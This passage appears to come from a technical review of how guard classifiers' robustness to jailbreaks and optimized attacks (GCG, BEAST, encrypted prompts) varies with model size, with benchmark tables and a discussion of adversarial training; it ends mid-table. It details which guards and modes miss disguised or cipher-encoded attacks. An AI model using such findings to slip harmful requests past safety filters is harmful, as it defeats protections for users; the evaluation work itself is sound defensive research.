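Across seven prompt sets, the larger guard has a higher average F1 than the smaller one (92.0 versus 90.9) and a lower false-positive rate (3.5% versus 4.3%). The developers say its extra capacity improves precision rather than recall. This fits poorly with their advice to choose the 4B version for stronger recall on adversarial prompts.

Size seems to reduce false alarms in other guards too. Anthropic's larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same catch rate. On XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's F1 rises with size from 84.6 to 89.3 in loose mode and from 85.7 to 90.8 in strict mode. An operator can use such a gain to block more attacks by lowering the threshold, but none of these developers reports how many more a guard of each size would catch.

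### The scores side by side

The table lists the developers' scores for their own guards. All are average F1 scores except ShieldGemma's, which are areas under the precision-recall curve multiplied by 100. The Qwen3Guard rows use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark.

| Guard family | Test | Disguised attacks in the test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B) | Two outside sets of prompts | Few or none | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
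| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | English prompts | Some | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| | English answers | Some | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| | Multilingual prompts | Few or none | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| | Multilingual answers | Some | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B, 8B) | General prompts | Some | 82.5 | | 82.8 |
| | General answers | Some | 84.8 | | 85.7 |
| | Multilingual prompts | Some | 80.8 | | 83.9 |
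| | Multilingual answers | Some | 80.7 | | 83.8 |
| | Attack prompts | Most or all | 97.2 | | 97.6 |
| Granite Guardian (2B, 8B) | Prompts and answers | Some | 67.4 | | 75.8 |
| HaloGuard (0.8B, 4B) | General prompts | Some | 90.9 | | 92.0 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because two teams can get very different results when they test the same guard on a benchmark of the same name. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, the Qwen Team reports a score of 70.5 for the 8B Qwen3Guard in strict mode, while Lin and colleagues report 90.9.

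Most of these tests contain few disguised prompts. The 100 handwritten requests in SimpleSafetyTests and the 239 HarmBench prompts are all direct. ToxicChat has some jailbreaks among its ordinary questions. WildGuardTest contains more, but neither team publishes separate scores for its plain and disguised prompts.

Differences of a point or less may also be due to chance or wrong labels. In loose mode, the 8B Qwen3Guard scores 98.5 on HarmBench and the 4B scores 99.2, a difference of about three prompts when the scores are converted to catch rates. HaloGuard's developers reviewed the harmful prompts that their guards appeared to miss and concluded that the benchmarks had mislabeled most of them. They have an interest in that conclusion, but if they are even partly right, one-point differences between sizes mean little.

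Scores differ much more between guard families than between sizes within a family. In the Qwen Team's test on English prompts, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard averages 88.1 and the 27B ShieldGemma averages 70.0. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a much smaller guard, uses the same ShieldGemma model as its example of a large guard that performs poorly. In *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, the 12B Llama Guard 4 scores 13 to 15 points below a 4B guard in English. Size may still matter, since these guards also differ in their rules, training data and base models, but a buyer cannot judge a guard by its parameter count.

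### The strict and loose modes of Qwen3Guard

Lin and colleagues tested all three sizes of Qwen3Guard in both modes, and their results show how much the apparent benefit of size depends on the threshold. The clearest example is the RTP-LX answer test, where the guard decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Their own guards average 83.6 and 88.4 on this test. Qwen3Guard's F1 rises with size in loose mode, from 82.6 to 86.8 and 87.1, but falls slightly in strict mode, from 79.9 to 79.6 and 78.9.

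| Test of Qwen3Guard | Mode | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX answers | Loose | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| | Strict | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| RTP-LX prompts | Loose | 41.7 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| | Strict | 75.5 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Attack prompts, three sets | Loose | 82.2 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| | Strict | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Answers to attacks, one set | Loose | 62.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| | Strict | 69.1 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

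The strict-mode decline is only one point, but from 0.6B to 8B the strict score falls in nine of the ten languages that Lin and colleagues list separately, while the loose score rises in all ten. Both modes use the same network and the same labels, so the difference must come from how they count "controversial" verdicts.

On RTP-LX prompts, both modes improve with size, and strict mode scores far higher at every size, so much of what Qwen3Guard marks as controversial there must be labeled harmful in the benchmark. On the answers, loose mode scores higher, so much of the controversial text seems to be labeled harmless. In strict mode, each harmless answer marked as controversial counts as a false alarm. The decline would make sense if the larger guards marked more of the harmless answers as controversial, but F1 alone cannot confirm this.

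Switching Qwen3Guard between loose and strict mode can affect its scores far more than changing its size. On RTP-LX prompts, switching modes at 8B shifts F1 by 36 points, while going from 0.6B to 8B adds 7 to 9. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for Chinese text, reports that the 0.6B model averages 49.1 in loose mode and 76.4 in strict mode on one group of harms.

### Scores on attack prompts

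Lin and colleagues also tested the guards on three sets of attacks: StrongREJECT, BreakShell (from an Alibaba security competition) and the attack prompts from the S-Eval benchmark. From 0.6B to 8B, Qwen3Guard's average on these attacks rises by 1.7 points in strict mode and falls by 3.6 in loose mode. The effect of the mode is the reverse of that on RTP-LX answers.

StrongREJECT barely contributes to either change, because every size scores at least 98.5 on it. Most of the loose-mode decline comes from BreakShell, where F1 drops from 77.9 at 0.6B to 70.3 at 4B and 68.2 at 8B. If BreakShell contains only harmful prompts, as collections of attacks usually do, the smallest guard labels about 64% of them unsafe and the largest about 52%.

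On the same assumption, the strict-mode scores imply that the 8B guard still labels about 90% of the BreakShell prompts either unsafe or controversial, about the same share as the 0.6B guard. However, the 8B guard labels about 39% of the prompts controversial, compared with about 27% for the 0.6B guard. A larger guard might be more sensitive to the innocent framing that a jailbreak puts around a request, and so less likely to label the request unsafe rather than controversial. Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

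An operator may prefer loose mode to avoid blocking harmless messages. On ToxicChat, the 8B guard scores 81.3 in loose mode and 63.7 in strict mode. But replacing the 0.6B guard with the 8B one in loose mode would use about thirteen times as much computation and, on BreakShell, block fewer attacks. In strict mode, the same replacement brings a small improvement, most of it on S-Eval, where F1 rises from 81.3 to 85.9.

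YuFeng-XGuard's two sizes score nearly the same on attack prompts. The 8B guard is 0.8 points ahead on BreakShell and 0.1 behind on S-Eval, and both guards score above 94 on every set. Scores this high leave little room for a larger guard to improve. They may also overstate how well the guards handle unfamiliar attacks, because Lin and colleagues, several of whom helped create S-Eval, describe it as a key foundation of their training data.

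The difference between sizes is larger when the guards check the answers that S-Eval's attacks produced: YuFeng-XGuard scores 79.6 at 0.6B and 82.3 at 8B, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode gains 3.2 points over the same range. All of these attack sets are static, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that YuFeng-XGuard may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks and to new attacks absent from its training data.

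## Two independent benchmarks that disagree about size

Most of the scores by size so far come from the guards' own developers. Two outside studies each tested several guard families on the same prompts and reached opposite conclusions about size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the smaller guard did better in two families, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. Nine months later, *TRACE* tested the same four guards and found that the larger one did better in both families. Much of the disagreement comes from how strict each guard was and how each study read its output.

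### Young's test of ten guards

Young tested ten open guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 English prompts. Of these prompts, 935 are harmful: 700 jailbreak prompts from two public collections, 100 plain requests from JailbreakBench, and 135 that Young wrote for the study. Young's prompts mostly present a harmful request as business, research or customer service. The other 510 prompts are harmless, and all but ten come from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations.

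Each guard received each prompt once and wrote an answer of up to 128 tokens at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. At 0.1, a guard that gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45% will write "Yes" about 88% of the time, so a single run adds noise only in close cases. A set of rules then converted each answer into a verdict.

The 8B Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%. ShieldGemma was more accurate at 2B (62.4%) than at 9B (54.7%), and Llama Guard 3 was more accurate at 1B (59.9%) than at 8B (48.4%). The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either pair, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain these differences.

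Young suggests that the larger guards overfit because they have more capacity to memorize the patterns of public benchmarks, while smaller ones have to learn something more general. The study therefore advises developers to consider smaller guards.

That advice relies on two pairs of guards. Granite Guardian shows the opposite pattern, with 81.0% for an 8B guard and 55.5% for a 5B one. However, these two belong to different releases, and the 5B guard wrote a substantive reply to the prompt instead of a verdict in 11.1% of cases.

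### How accuracy rewards a strict guard

Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. With 935 harmful prompts out of 1,445,

accuracy = 0.647 × (share of harmful prompts caught) + 0.353 × (share of harmless prompts allowed)

A guard that flagged every message would score 64.7%, more than any of the four guards in the two pairs. The table shows the four guards' results, recomputed from the accuracies Young gives for harmful and harmless prompts.

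| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy on a half-and-half test | Catch rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% | 60.9% | 21.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 19.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% | 69.6% | 39.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 64.1% | 28.1 |
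| A guard that flags everything | 100% | 0% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 0 |

The last column is a measure that statisticians call Youden's J. It is 100 for a perfect guard and 0 for one that flags at random, however often it does so. (The calculation treats every wrong verdict on a harmless prompt as a false alarm.)

The two sizes of Llama Guard 3 differ mainly in strictness. The 1B guard caught many more attacks, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B. Their J values are 2.6 points apart, and sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 6 points. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the 1B guard's lead in accuracy would shrink from 11.5 points to 1.3.

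Random flagging would have closed about half of the original gap. If an operator ran the 8B guard and also blocked a random 34% of the messages it allowed, the false-positive rate would match the 1B guard's. Accuracy in the study would rise from 48.4% to 54.0%, although the guard would be no better at recognizing attacks.

J doesn't completely remove the effect of the threshold. A guard that flags almost nothing has a J near zero even if it ranks harmful text well above harmless text. The 8B guard, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%, is close to that extreme, so its J may understate its ability. An operator can change its strictness by using the probability of the first token as a score and applying a threshold to it, as Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes. Young used only the written verdicts, so the study compares the guards at one setting each.

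### The gap that remains for ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma's result is harder to explain by strictness. The 2B guard caught 12.7 percentage points more of the attacks than the 9B but flagged only 1.6 points more of the harmless prompts. The difference in J is 11.1 points, about twice what sampling error would readily produce. Strictness may still account for part of the gap, because a small change in threshold can change the catch rate a lot, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much.

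The prompt template is another possible cause. Young tested five of the guards, including the 2B ShieldGemma but not the 9B, with seven templates each. The 2B guard's accuracy ranged from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with one designed for a different guard, a difference of 20.7 points and more than twice the gap between the two sizes. The 2B guard still scored above the 9B's 54.7% with six of the seven templates, so the template could explain the gap only if it hurt the 9B in particular. It may have, since guards differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the template. Across the same seven templates, accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for the 8B Qwen3Guard and by 6.8 points for NVIDIA's 8B guard.

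Reading the verdict out of generated text adds more uncertainty. Young had every guard write an answer and searched it for a verdict, instead of using ShieldGemma's probability score. On the public jailbreaks from the TrustAIRLab collection, the guards were wrong in 56.9% of cases but let the prompt through in 45.9%. The other 11% of cases were presumably answers that the parsing rules could not interpret. Young acknowledges that parsing may introduce errors and reports that 13% to 21% of the NVIDIA guard's outputs were unreadable in the template experiment, but gives no rate for ShieldGemma.

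The labels also differ from the rules the guards learned. In one of the new attack prompts, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Another tells the model to act as an assistant without restrictions but asks it for nothing harmful. ShieldGemma can lose points on such prompts even when it follows its narrow rules correctly, while a guard that flags them for the wrong reasons gains points.

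### Testing the overfitting explanation

Both of the larger guards trailed even on the public prompts, by 8.7 points for ShieldGemma and 9.8 for Llama Guard 3. If they had memorized public benchmarks, they should have done well on those prompts and poorly on new ones.

The comparison between public and new prompts also needs a correction, because 38% of the public prompts are harmless and only 7% of the new ones are. A permissive guard gets most of its correct answers on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of attacks. The drops Young reports for Llama Guard 3, 26.2 points of accuracy at 8B and 9.9 at 1B, seem to support the explanation but don't account for this difference.

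The next table separates the attacks from the harmless prompts. It assumes that each guard allowed the ten harmless new prompts at its usual rate. If that assumption is wrong, the catch rates on new attacks would change by at most 7 points.

| Guard | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Change in catch rate | Change in accuracy that Young reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59% | 50% | −9 | −9.9 |
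| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | 19% | −3 | −26.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% | 23% | −26 | −38.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 25% | −9 | −27.8 |

Neither larger guard lost clearly more accuracy than the smaller guard in its family, and the 9B ShieldGemma lost much less than the 2B. On the new prompts alone, the 9B was slightly more accurate, at 29.7% against 27.6%, a difference of three prompts out of 145. These two families therefore don't support the hypothesis that larger guards overfit.

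Llama Guard 3 1B is still far more accurate than the 8B on the new prompts, at 51.0% against 24.8%, but a guard that flagged everything would score 93%. The 1B caught about 50% of the new attacks and wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, while the 8B caught about 19% and wrongly flagged 3%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives 14 points for the 1B and 17 for the 8B, which is too close to tell them apart with so few prompts.

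With the same correction, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard catches about 91% of public attacks and 30% of new ones, so overfitting remains plausible for this model. Young notes that a change in prompt style alone could also produce this gap. The study tests only one size of Qwen3Guard, so it cannot show whether a smaller version's catch rate would have fallen less.

### Prompts, reasoning traces and answers

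*TRACE* comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco. It tests guards on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps, called the reasoning trace, can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal.

The benchmark draws on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two public datasets. The harmful prompts come from S-Eval and use ten attack strategies, and the harmless ones come from WildChat. Four small reasoning models, two of them altered to suppress refusals, responded to the prompts, producing 5,000 complete sets of a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer. Three large language models labeled each part by majority vote, and people relabeled the cases for which the models could not quote valid evidence.

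The study covers 18 guards, including five families at more than one size. The table gives their F1 scores in order of size.

| Guard family | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | 48.4, 73.1 | 52.9, 63.1 | 51.0, 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | 49.4, 60.5 | 53.9, 59.0 | 50.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | 85.5, 88.3, 88.4 | 71.8, 72.0, 75.7 | 81.5, 83.1, 83.6 |
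| PolyGuard (0.5B, 8B) | 83.5, 91.2 | 65.9, 82.6 | 68.7, 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B, 8B) | 88.2, 88.3 | 76.6, 84.3 | 81.7, 86.1 |

Every increase in size raises the score at every stage, though some gains are tiny. YuFeng-XGuard gains almost nothing on prompts but 7.7 points on traces. Larger models may have more of an advantage on long traces because the harmful passage can be hard to find among harmless steps, but *TRACE* does not test that explanation.

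PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, has the largest gain on traces, at 16.7 points. The comparison between its two sizes is also relatively well controlled, because both were trained from Qwen2.5 models on the same 1.91 million examples.

F1 also favors strict guards. If a share b of the items is harmful, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), which on this benchmark is roughly 70% for prompts, 63% for traces and 62% for answers. Both sizes of ShieldGemma score below these values at every stage. The 9B guard's lead over the 2B could therefore come from flagging more text, in which case it would be as weak a sign of ability as the 2B guard's lead in accuracy.

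For several other pairs, the published figures do show that the larger guard separated harmful from harmless text better. At a given F1 on this benchmark, J is highest when a guard raises no false alarms, where it equals F1 / (2 − F1), so each smaller guard's F1 gives an upper limit on its J. Among the larger guards, J can be calculated directly for the 8B versions of PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard from error rates in *TRACE*. The paper also reports that Llama Guard 3 8B had higher precision than recall, which gives a lower limit on its J.

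| Guard family | Stage | J of the smaller guard | J of the larger guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | Prompts | At most 32 | At least 37 |
| | Answers | At most 34 | At least 38 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B, 8B) | Prompts | At most 72 | 81 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B, 8B) | Reasoning traces | At most 62 | 71 |
| | Answers | At most 69 | 75 |

These values apply only to the thresholds in the study, and a smaller guard might do better at a different threshold. But the larger guards' lead in these five comparisons cannot be due to greater strictness alone, because flagging more prompts at random never raises J.

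### Encrypted instructions

One of the ten attack strategies hides the request in a cipher or another encoding, and it lowered the guards' scores more than any other. The F1 scores on this part of the benchmark no longer rise steadily with size.

| Guard family | Encrypted prompts | Traces that follow them | Answers that follow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | 37.1, 55.0 | 44.6, 1.9 | 33.1, 2.9 |
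| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | 47.3, 47.3 | 55.5, 55.5 | 40.1, 40.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | 2.4, 24.8, 43.5 | 0.0, 0.0, 3.7 | 18.2, 5.6, 5.7 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B, 8B) | 2.3, 4.6 | 38.2, 15.3 | 42.3, 29.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B, 8B) | 46.0, 48.4 | 5.5, 38.9 | 11.1, 35.2 |

The two sizes of ShieldGemma have identical scores in both languages and at all three stages, almost certainly because both flagged everything. Flagging everything would produce these scores, to two decimals, if this part of the benchmark has 271 items, with 84 prompts, 104 traces and 68 answers labeled harmful. If so, ShieldGemma's row is a baseline for a guard that flags every item regardless of its text.

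Compared with that row, the smaller guards' successes mostly disappear. Llama Guard 3 1B scores 44.6 on traces against the 8B's 1.9, but random guessing would score about 43. PolyGuard's smaller version does worse than random guessing on traces, and on answers it scores only two points above a guard that flags everything. The larger Llama Guard 3 shows some ability on encrypted prompts, where it scores nearly eight points above the ShieldGemma row, but it misses almost all of the harmful traces and answers that follow.

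The labels on encrypted prompts are also doubtful. S-Eval applies its attacks to unsafe requests, but according to the reconstructed counts, the three labeling models marked only 31% of the encrypted prompts as unsafe. They may have failed to decode many of the others. If so, a guard that correctly flags a disguised request is scored as raising a false alarm, and the scores on encrypted prompts cannot show whether larger guards resist this attack better.

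### More parameters or more training examples

*TRACE* also compares two guards of the same size. The 8B versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are both built on Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.80 million. They score almost the same on prompts (88.4 and 88.3), but YuFeng-XGuard is 8.5 points ahead on traces and 2.5 points ahead on answers.

YuFeng-XGuard's lead on traces is more than twice the gain from scaling Qwen3Guard from 0.6B to 8B. Even the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard scores slightly higher on traces than the 8B Qwen3Guard, 76.6 against 75.7. A developer could get more from better training than from thirteen times the parameters, although the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard was trained using the 8B version.

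*TRACE* cautions that the number of examples may not be the reason, because the two guards also differ in data quality, labeling and training settings. YuFeng-XGuard probably has an advantage on this particular benchmark, because its training data drew on S-Eval, the source of all the benchmark's harmful prompts. Octopus, a 14B guard trained on 200,000 S-Eval examples, also beats the 8B Qwen3Guard on traces, with a score of 80.1, but scores almost six points lower than it on prompts.

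*UniGuard* (2026) is a more controlled test of how training and size compare. It gave Qwen3Guard models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B further training to help them handle formats they had not seen before. The 4B version was slightly better than the 0.6B on two benchmarks and about equal on a third, and the 8B did not consistently beat the 4B. But the 4B version was much better than the Qwen3Guard model it started from. *UniGuard* concludes that generalizing across formats depends more on the structure of the training signal than on size alone. Reasoning traces are also an unfamiliar format for most guards, so suitable training might make up much of a small guard's disadvantage on them.

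Parameter count predicts little about performance across model families, as in the developers' own tests. In *TRACE*, the 12B Llama Guard 4 scores below the 8B Llama Guard 3 at every stage, and by more than 12 points on traces. *GLiGuard* reports that its own 0.3B guard averages 87.7 F1 on prompts, compared with 82.5 for Llama Guard 4 and 88.7 for the 8B Qwen3Guard.

### How both results can be true

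The two benchmarks conflict less on Llama Guard 3 than their headline scores suggest. The 8B guard was permissive in both. This greatly lowered its accuracy in Young's benchmark because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, but it separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the smaller guard did. On the prompts and answers in *TRACE*, the 8B guard separated harmful from harmless text better than the smaller guard.

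Meta's own test also favors the 8B. *Llama Guard 3 1B*, the smaller guard's model card, gives English F1 scores of 0.899 for the 1B and 0.939 for the 8B, with false-positive rates of 9.0% and 4.0%. Together with the precision and recall on the 8B's card, these figures imply that the 1B caught about 91% of harmful answers and the 8B about 93%. The test follows the same rules as the guards' training and consists of ordinary harmful content, so it is much easier than a set of jailbreaks.

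Even this pair differs in more than size. The 1B comes from Llama 3.2 and the 8B from Llama 3.1, and the 8B had extra training on search and code tools. Meta also made a compressed version of the 1B, trained on the 8B's outputs. Its English F1 is 0.904, slightly above the ordinary 1B's, but it scores 0.737 on XSTest, compared with 0.821 for the ordinary 1B.

ShieldGemma's results are harder to reconcile, because the same guards behaved in opposite ways in the two studies. In Young's test, they wrongly flagged only 4% to 6% of harmless prompts but missed more than half of the attacks. In *TRACE*, their false alarms far outnumbered the attacks they missed. The 2B guard had an F1 of 49.4 on prompts, with recall above precision, so fewer than half of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Random flagging would have done better, because more than half of the prompts in the set are unsafe.

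Different prompts could explain part of this reversal, but a reversal this large suggests that the template or the method of reading the output changed how the guards worked. Google's developers found that the 9B was slightly better on average when they used the scores as intended. Neither outside study is good evidence about how size affects ShieldGemma until someone repeats the test with those scores.

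### What a decisive test would hold fixed

A decisive test would train base models of several sizes from one release on the same examples, under the same labeling rules, and tune the learning rate separately for each size. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard already come close to using the same examples and labeling rules across sizes.

Testers should then give every guard size the same template and record the probability of the verdict instead of searching generated text for it. They can use those probabilities to equalize false-positive rates on a separate set of harmless prompts. With 5,000 such prompts and a target of 1%, sampling error would leave the true rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The harmful prompts must also be harmful under the rules the guards learned.

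The number of new attacks matters just as much. If two guards each catch about half of the attacks, a tester needs roughly 1,600 attacks to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between them. Fewer are needed if the guards tend to fail on the same prompts. With Young's 135 new attacks, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 12 percentage points. An adaptive test would also need new attacks for each guard size.

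Anthropic's experiment with five model sizes met several of these conditions. A much smaller experiment would clarify the dispute over open guards. Someone could rerun the four disputed guards on Young's prompts, save the probabilities, and compare catch rates with each guard's threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts.

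## Classifiers from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters under optimized attack

Nearly all the comparisons so far tested guards on fixed sets of prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) instead used an automated search that adjusted the attack on each classifier until the classifier failed or the search ran out of steps. The team, from FAR.AI and two institutions in Montreal, posted the study in July 2024 and published the final version at ICML in 2025. The classifiers tested span a 1,500-fold range of sizes, and most of them judge something other than harm. Larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but no better on others. Further training on successful attacks helped at every size.

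### Ten Pythia models and six tasks

Most of the classifiers come from Pythia, a series of ten research language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. In Anthropic's experiment, the larger models had also had more pretraining, so Pythia better isolates the effect of parameter count. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a classification head, leaving the smallest model with 7.6 million parameters and the largest with 11.6 billion.

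The second family is Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its developers have published less about its training, but Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model learned from the most data, 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 10.5 trillion for each of the larger ones.

Each classifier was trained on 20,000 examples of one task. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers before any attack. Each figure is the lowest from several training runs.

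| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6M | 11.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords in the prompt are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
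| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The Harmless task is the closest to a guard's job, but it requires comparing two conversations, and even the largest classifiers do not do this well. Guessing would score about 50%.

### Three automated searches

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to a text without changing the original words. A spam email with ten odd words at the end is still spam, so a classifier that no longer labels it spam has made a mistake.

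The simplest attack tries random strings until one works. The strongest, a gradient search called GCG, improves the string step by step, using the classifier's weights to find the changes that would most increase the error. A third attack, BEAST, builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates, using the classifier's scores but not its weights. GCG and BEAST search for a new string for each text, which makes them more powerful than a search for one string that works on many texts.

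For these classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. If a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 emails correctly and the attack changes its label on 490 of those, the rate is 50%. The 20 original mistakes don't count, because including them would make an inaccurate classifier seem easy to attack.

An attack succeeds if it gets spam labeled as ordinary email or ordinary email labeled as spam. A classifier that leaned heavily toward "spam" would resist the first kind of attack but be more vulnerable to the second. Strictness therefore helps little here, whereas it strongly affected the accuracy scores in Young's benchmark.

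### How the study counts compute

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations each side needs. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens, the usual approximations are:

reading the text = 2 × N × D

computing gradients = 4 × N × D

training on the text = 6 × N × D

Pretraining a Pythia model therefore took about 6 × N × 300 billion operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the smallest classifier and 2.1 × 10²² for the largest.

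The compute needed for each attack step is also proportional to N, so the researchers express attack compute as a share of the target's pretraining compute. For any Pythia model, an attack that uses a millionth of that compute uses as much as training the model on 300,000 tokens. Searches of equal length use the same share at every model size, although a search against the 11.6B classifier takes about 1,500 times as much compute as one against the 7.6M classifier.

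### Larger classifiers without adversarial training

On film reviews, GCG had a median success rate of almost 100% against the 7.6M Pythia classifier and less than 20% against the largest. On WordLength, larger classifiers were no more robust than smaller ones. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7B classifier than against the 124M one.

Success rates are comparable only within a task, because the researchers adjusted the search length to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. They allowed GCG ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the other tasks. The random search and BEAST produced similar patterns, though model size had a weaker effect.

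Chance explains some of the unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a post on the first version of the study, describes repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds and from slightly earlier snapshots of the same Pythia models. Changing the seed or snapshot could affect robustness more than a doubling of model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Training can produce many different models that perform equally well on ordinary text but differ on attacked text. Since Pythia's developers had trained each size only once, a dip between two neighboring sizes may be due more to differences between those two training runs than to size.

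This caution also applies to the guard comparisons. Developers usually release one guard of each size, so a tester who finds the 8B more robust than the 4B has compared only two training runs, and the difference may be due to chance. The fall on IMDB is much harder to attribute to chance, because seven of the ten Pythia sizes are at least ten times larger than the smallest.

Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen models had learned from text written by larger ones, which might make them equally robust on an easy task but not on a hard one. The extra data that the 0.5B model probably received could have a similar effect. Most current open guards are built from newer models like these, so greater size may improve their robustness on easy decisions less than the film-review result suggests.

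*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, 2024), a workshop paper from the same project, reported little to no benefit from size in undefended models. The final version makes the weaker claim that size alone does not consistently improve robustness.

### What more attack compute buys

The success rate rises much more regularly with the attacker's compute than it falls with the classifier's size. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attack compute, the researchers fit the line

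log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If a is 1, doubling the compute raises the odds to 2 to 9, a success rate of 18%. If a is 0.5, the rate rises to about 14%. Attacks on a robust classifier have a low initial success rate and a small a, so more compute helps the attacker little.

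Under GCG, *a* generally decreased with the size of the Pythia classifier on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, and hardly changed on PasswordMatch and WordLength. It increased with size in two cases, under the random search on WordLength and under BEAST on Spam. A larger classifier can therefore resist one search better than a smaller classifier does but weaken faster under another search on the same task.

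Attackers also needed more steps to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia classifiers. Against Qwen2.5 classifiers, they needed about the same number of steps at every size, and the larger classifiers took more compute to attack only because each step used more.

### Adversarial training by size

Adversarial training adds successful attacks to a classifier's training data. In each round, the researchers attacked some of the training texts, added the results to a growing pool with their correct labels, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. They sampled recent and high-loss attacks more often. They also lengthened the search from round to round, because a fixed attack soon stopped causing mistakes. The smallest Pythia classifier went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, which kept total compute roughly similar.

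On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of the test attack, a 128-step GCG search, from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. On film reviews, the 1,500-fold increase in size had reduced the success rate by a similar amount, but against a search of only ten steps.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to become equally robust. They still needed more compute overall, because each example requires more compute to find and to train on. A classifier ten times as large would have to need only about a tenth as many examples to match the smaller one's total compute, and the actual reduction was smaller than that.

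The kind of efficiency that matters depends on the source of the attacks. An automated search can produce as many attacks as the developer is willing to pay for, so a small classifier can make up for slower learning with more rounds. Human testers are slow and expensive, so a developer with only a few hundred of their jailbreaks would benefit from a classifier that learns more from each one. The 2024 post by Howe and colleagues calls the advantage of larger models in that situation profound, but all the attacks in the experiment came from automated searches.

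The post also reported that larger classifiers leveled off at higher robustness, though it noted that the smaller ones might have caught up with more rounds. The final paper found that large and small classifiers improved at similar rates. A large classifier that started out more robust stayed ahead, but its lead did not grow.

### Attacks that the training did not include

An attacker may use a method the developer never trained against. To simulate this, Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on another.

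| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result by size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A longer GCG search | Robustness carried over at every size |
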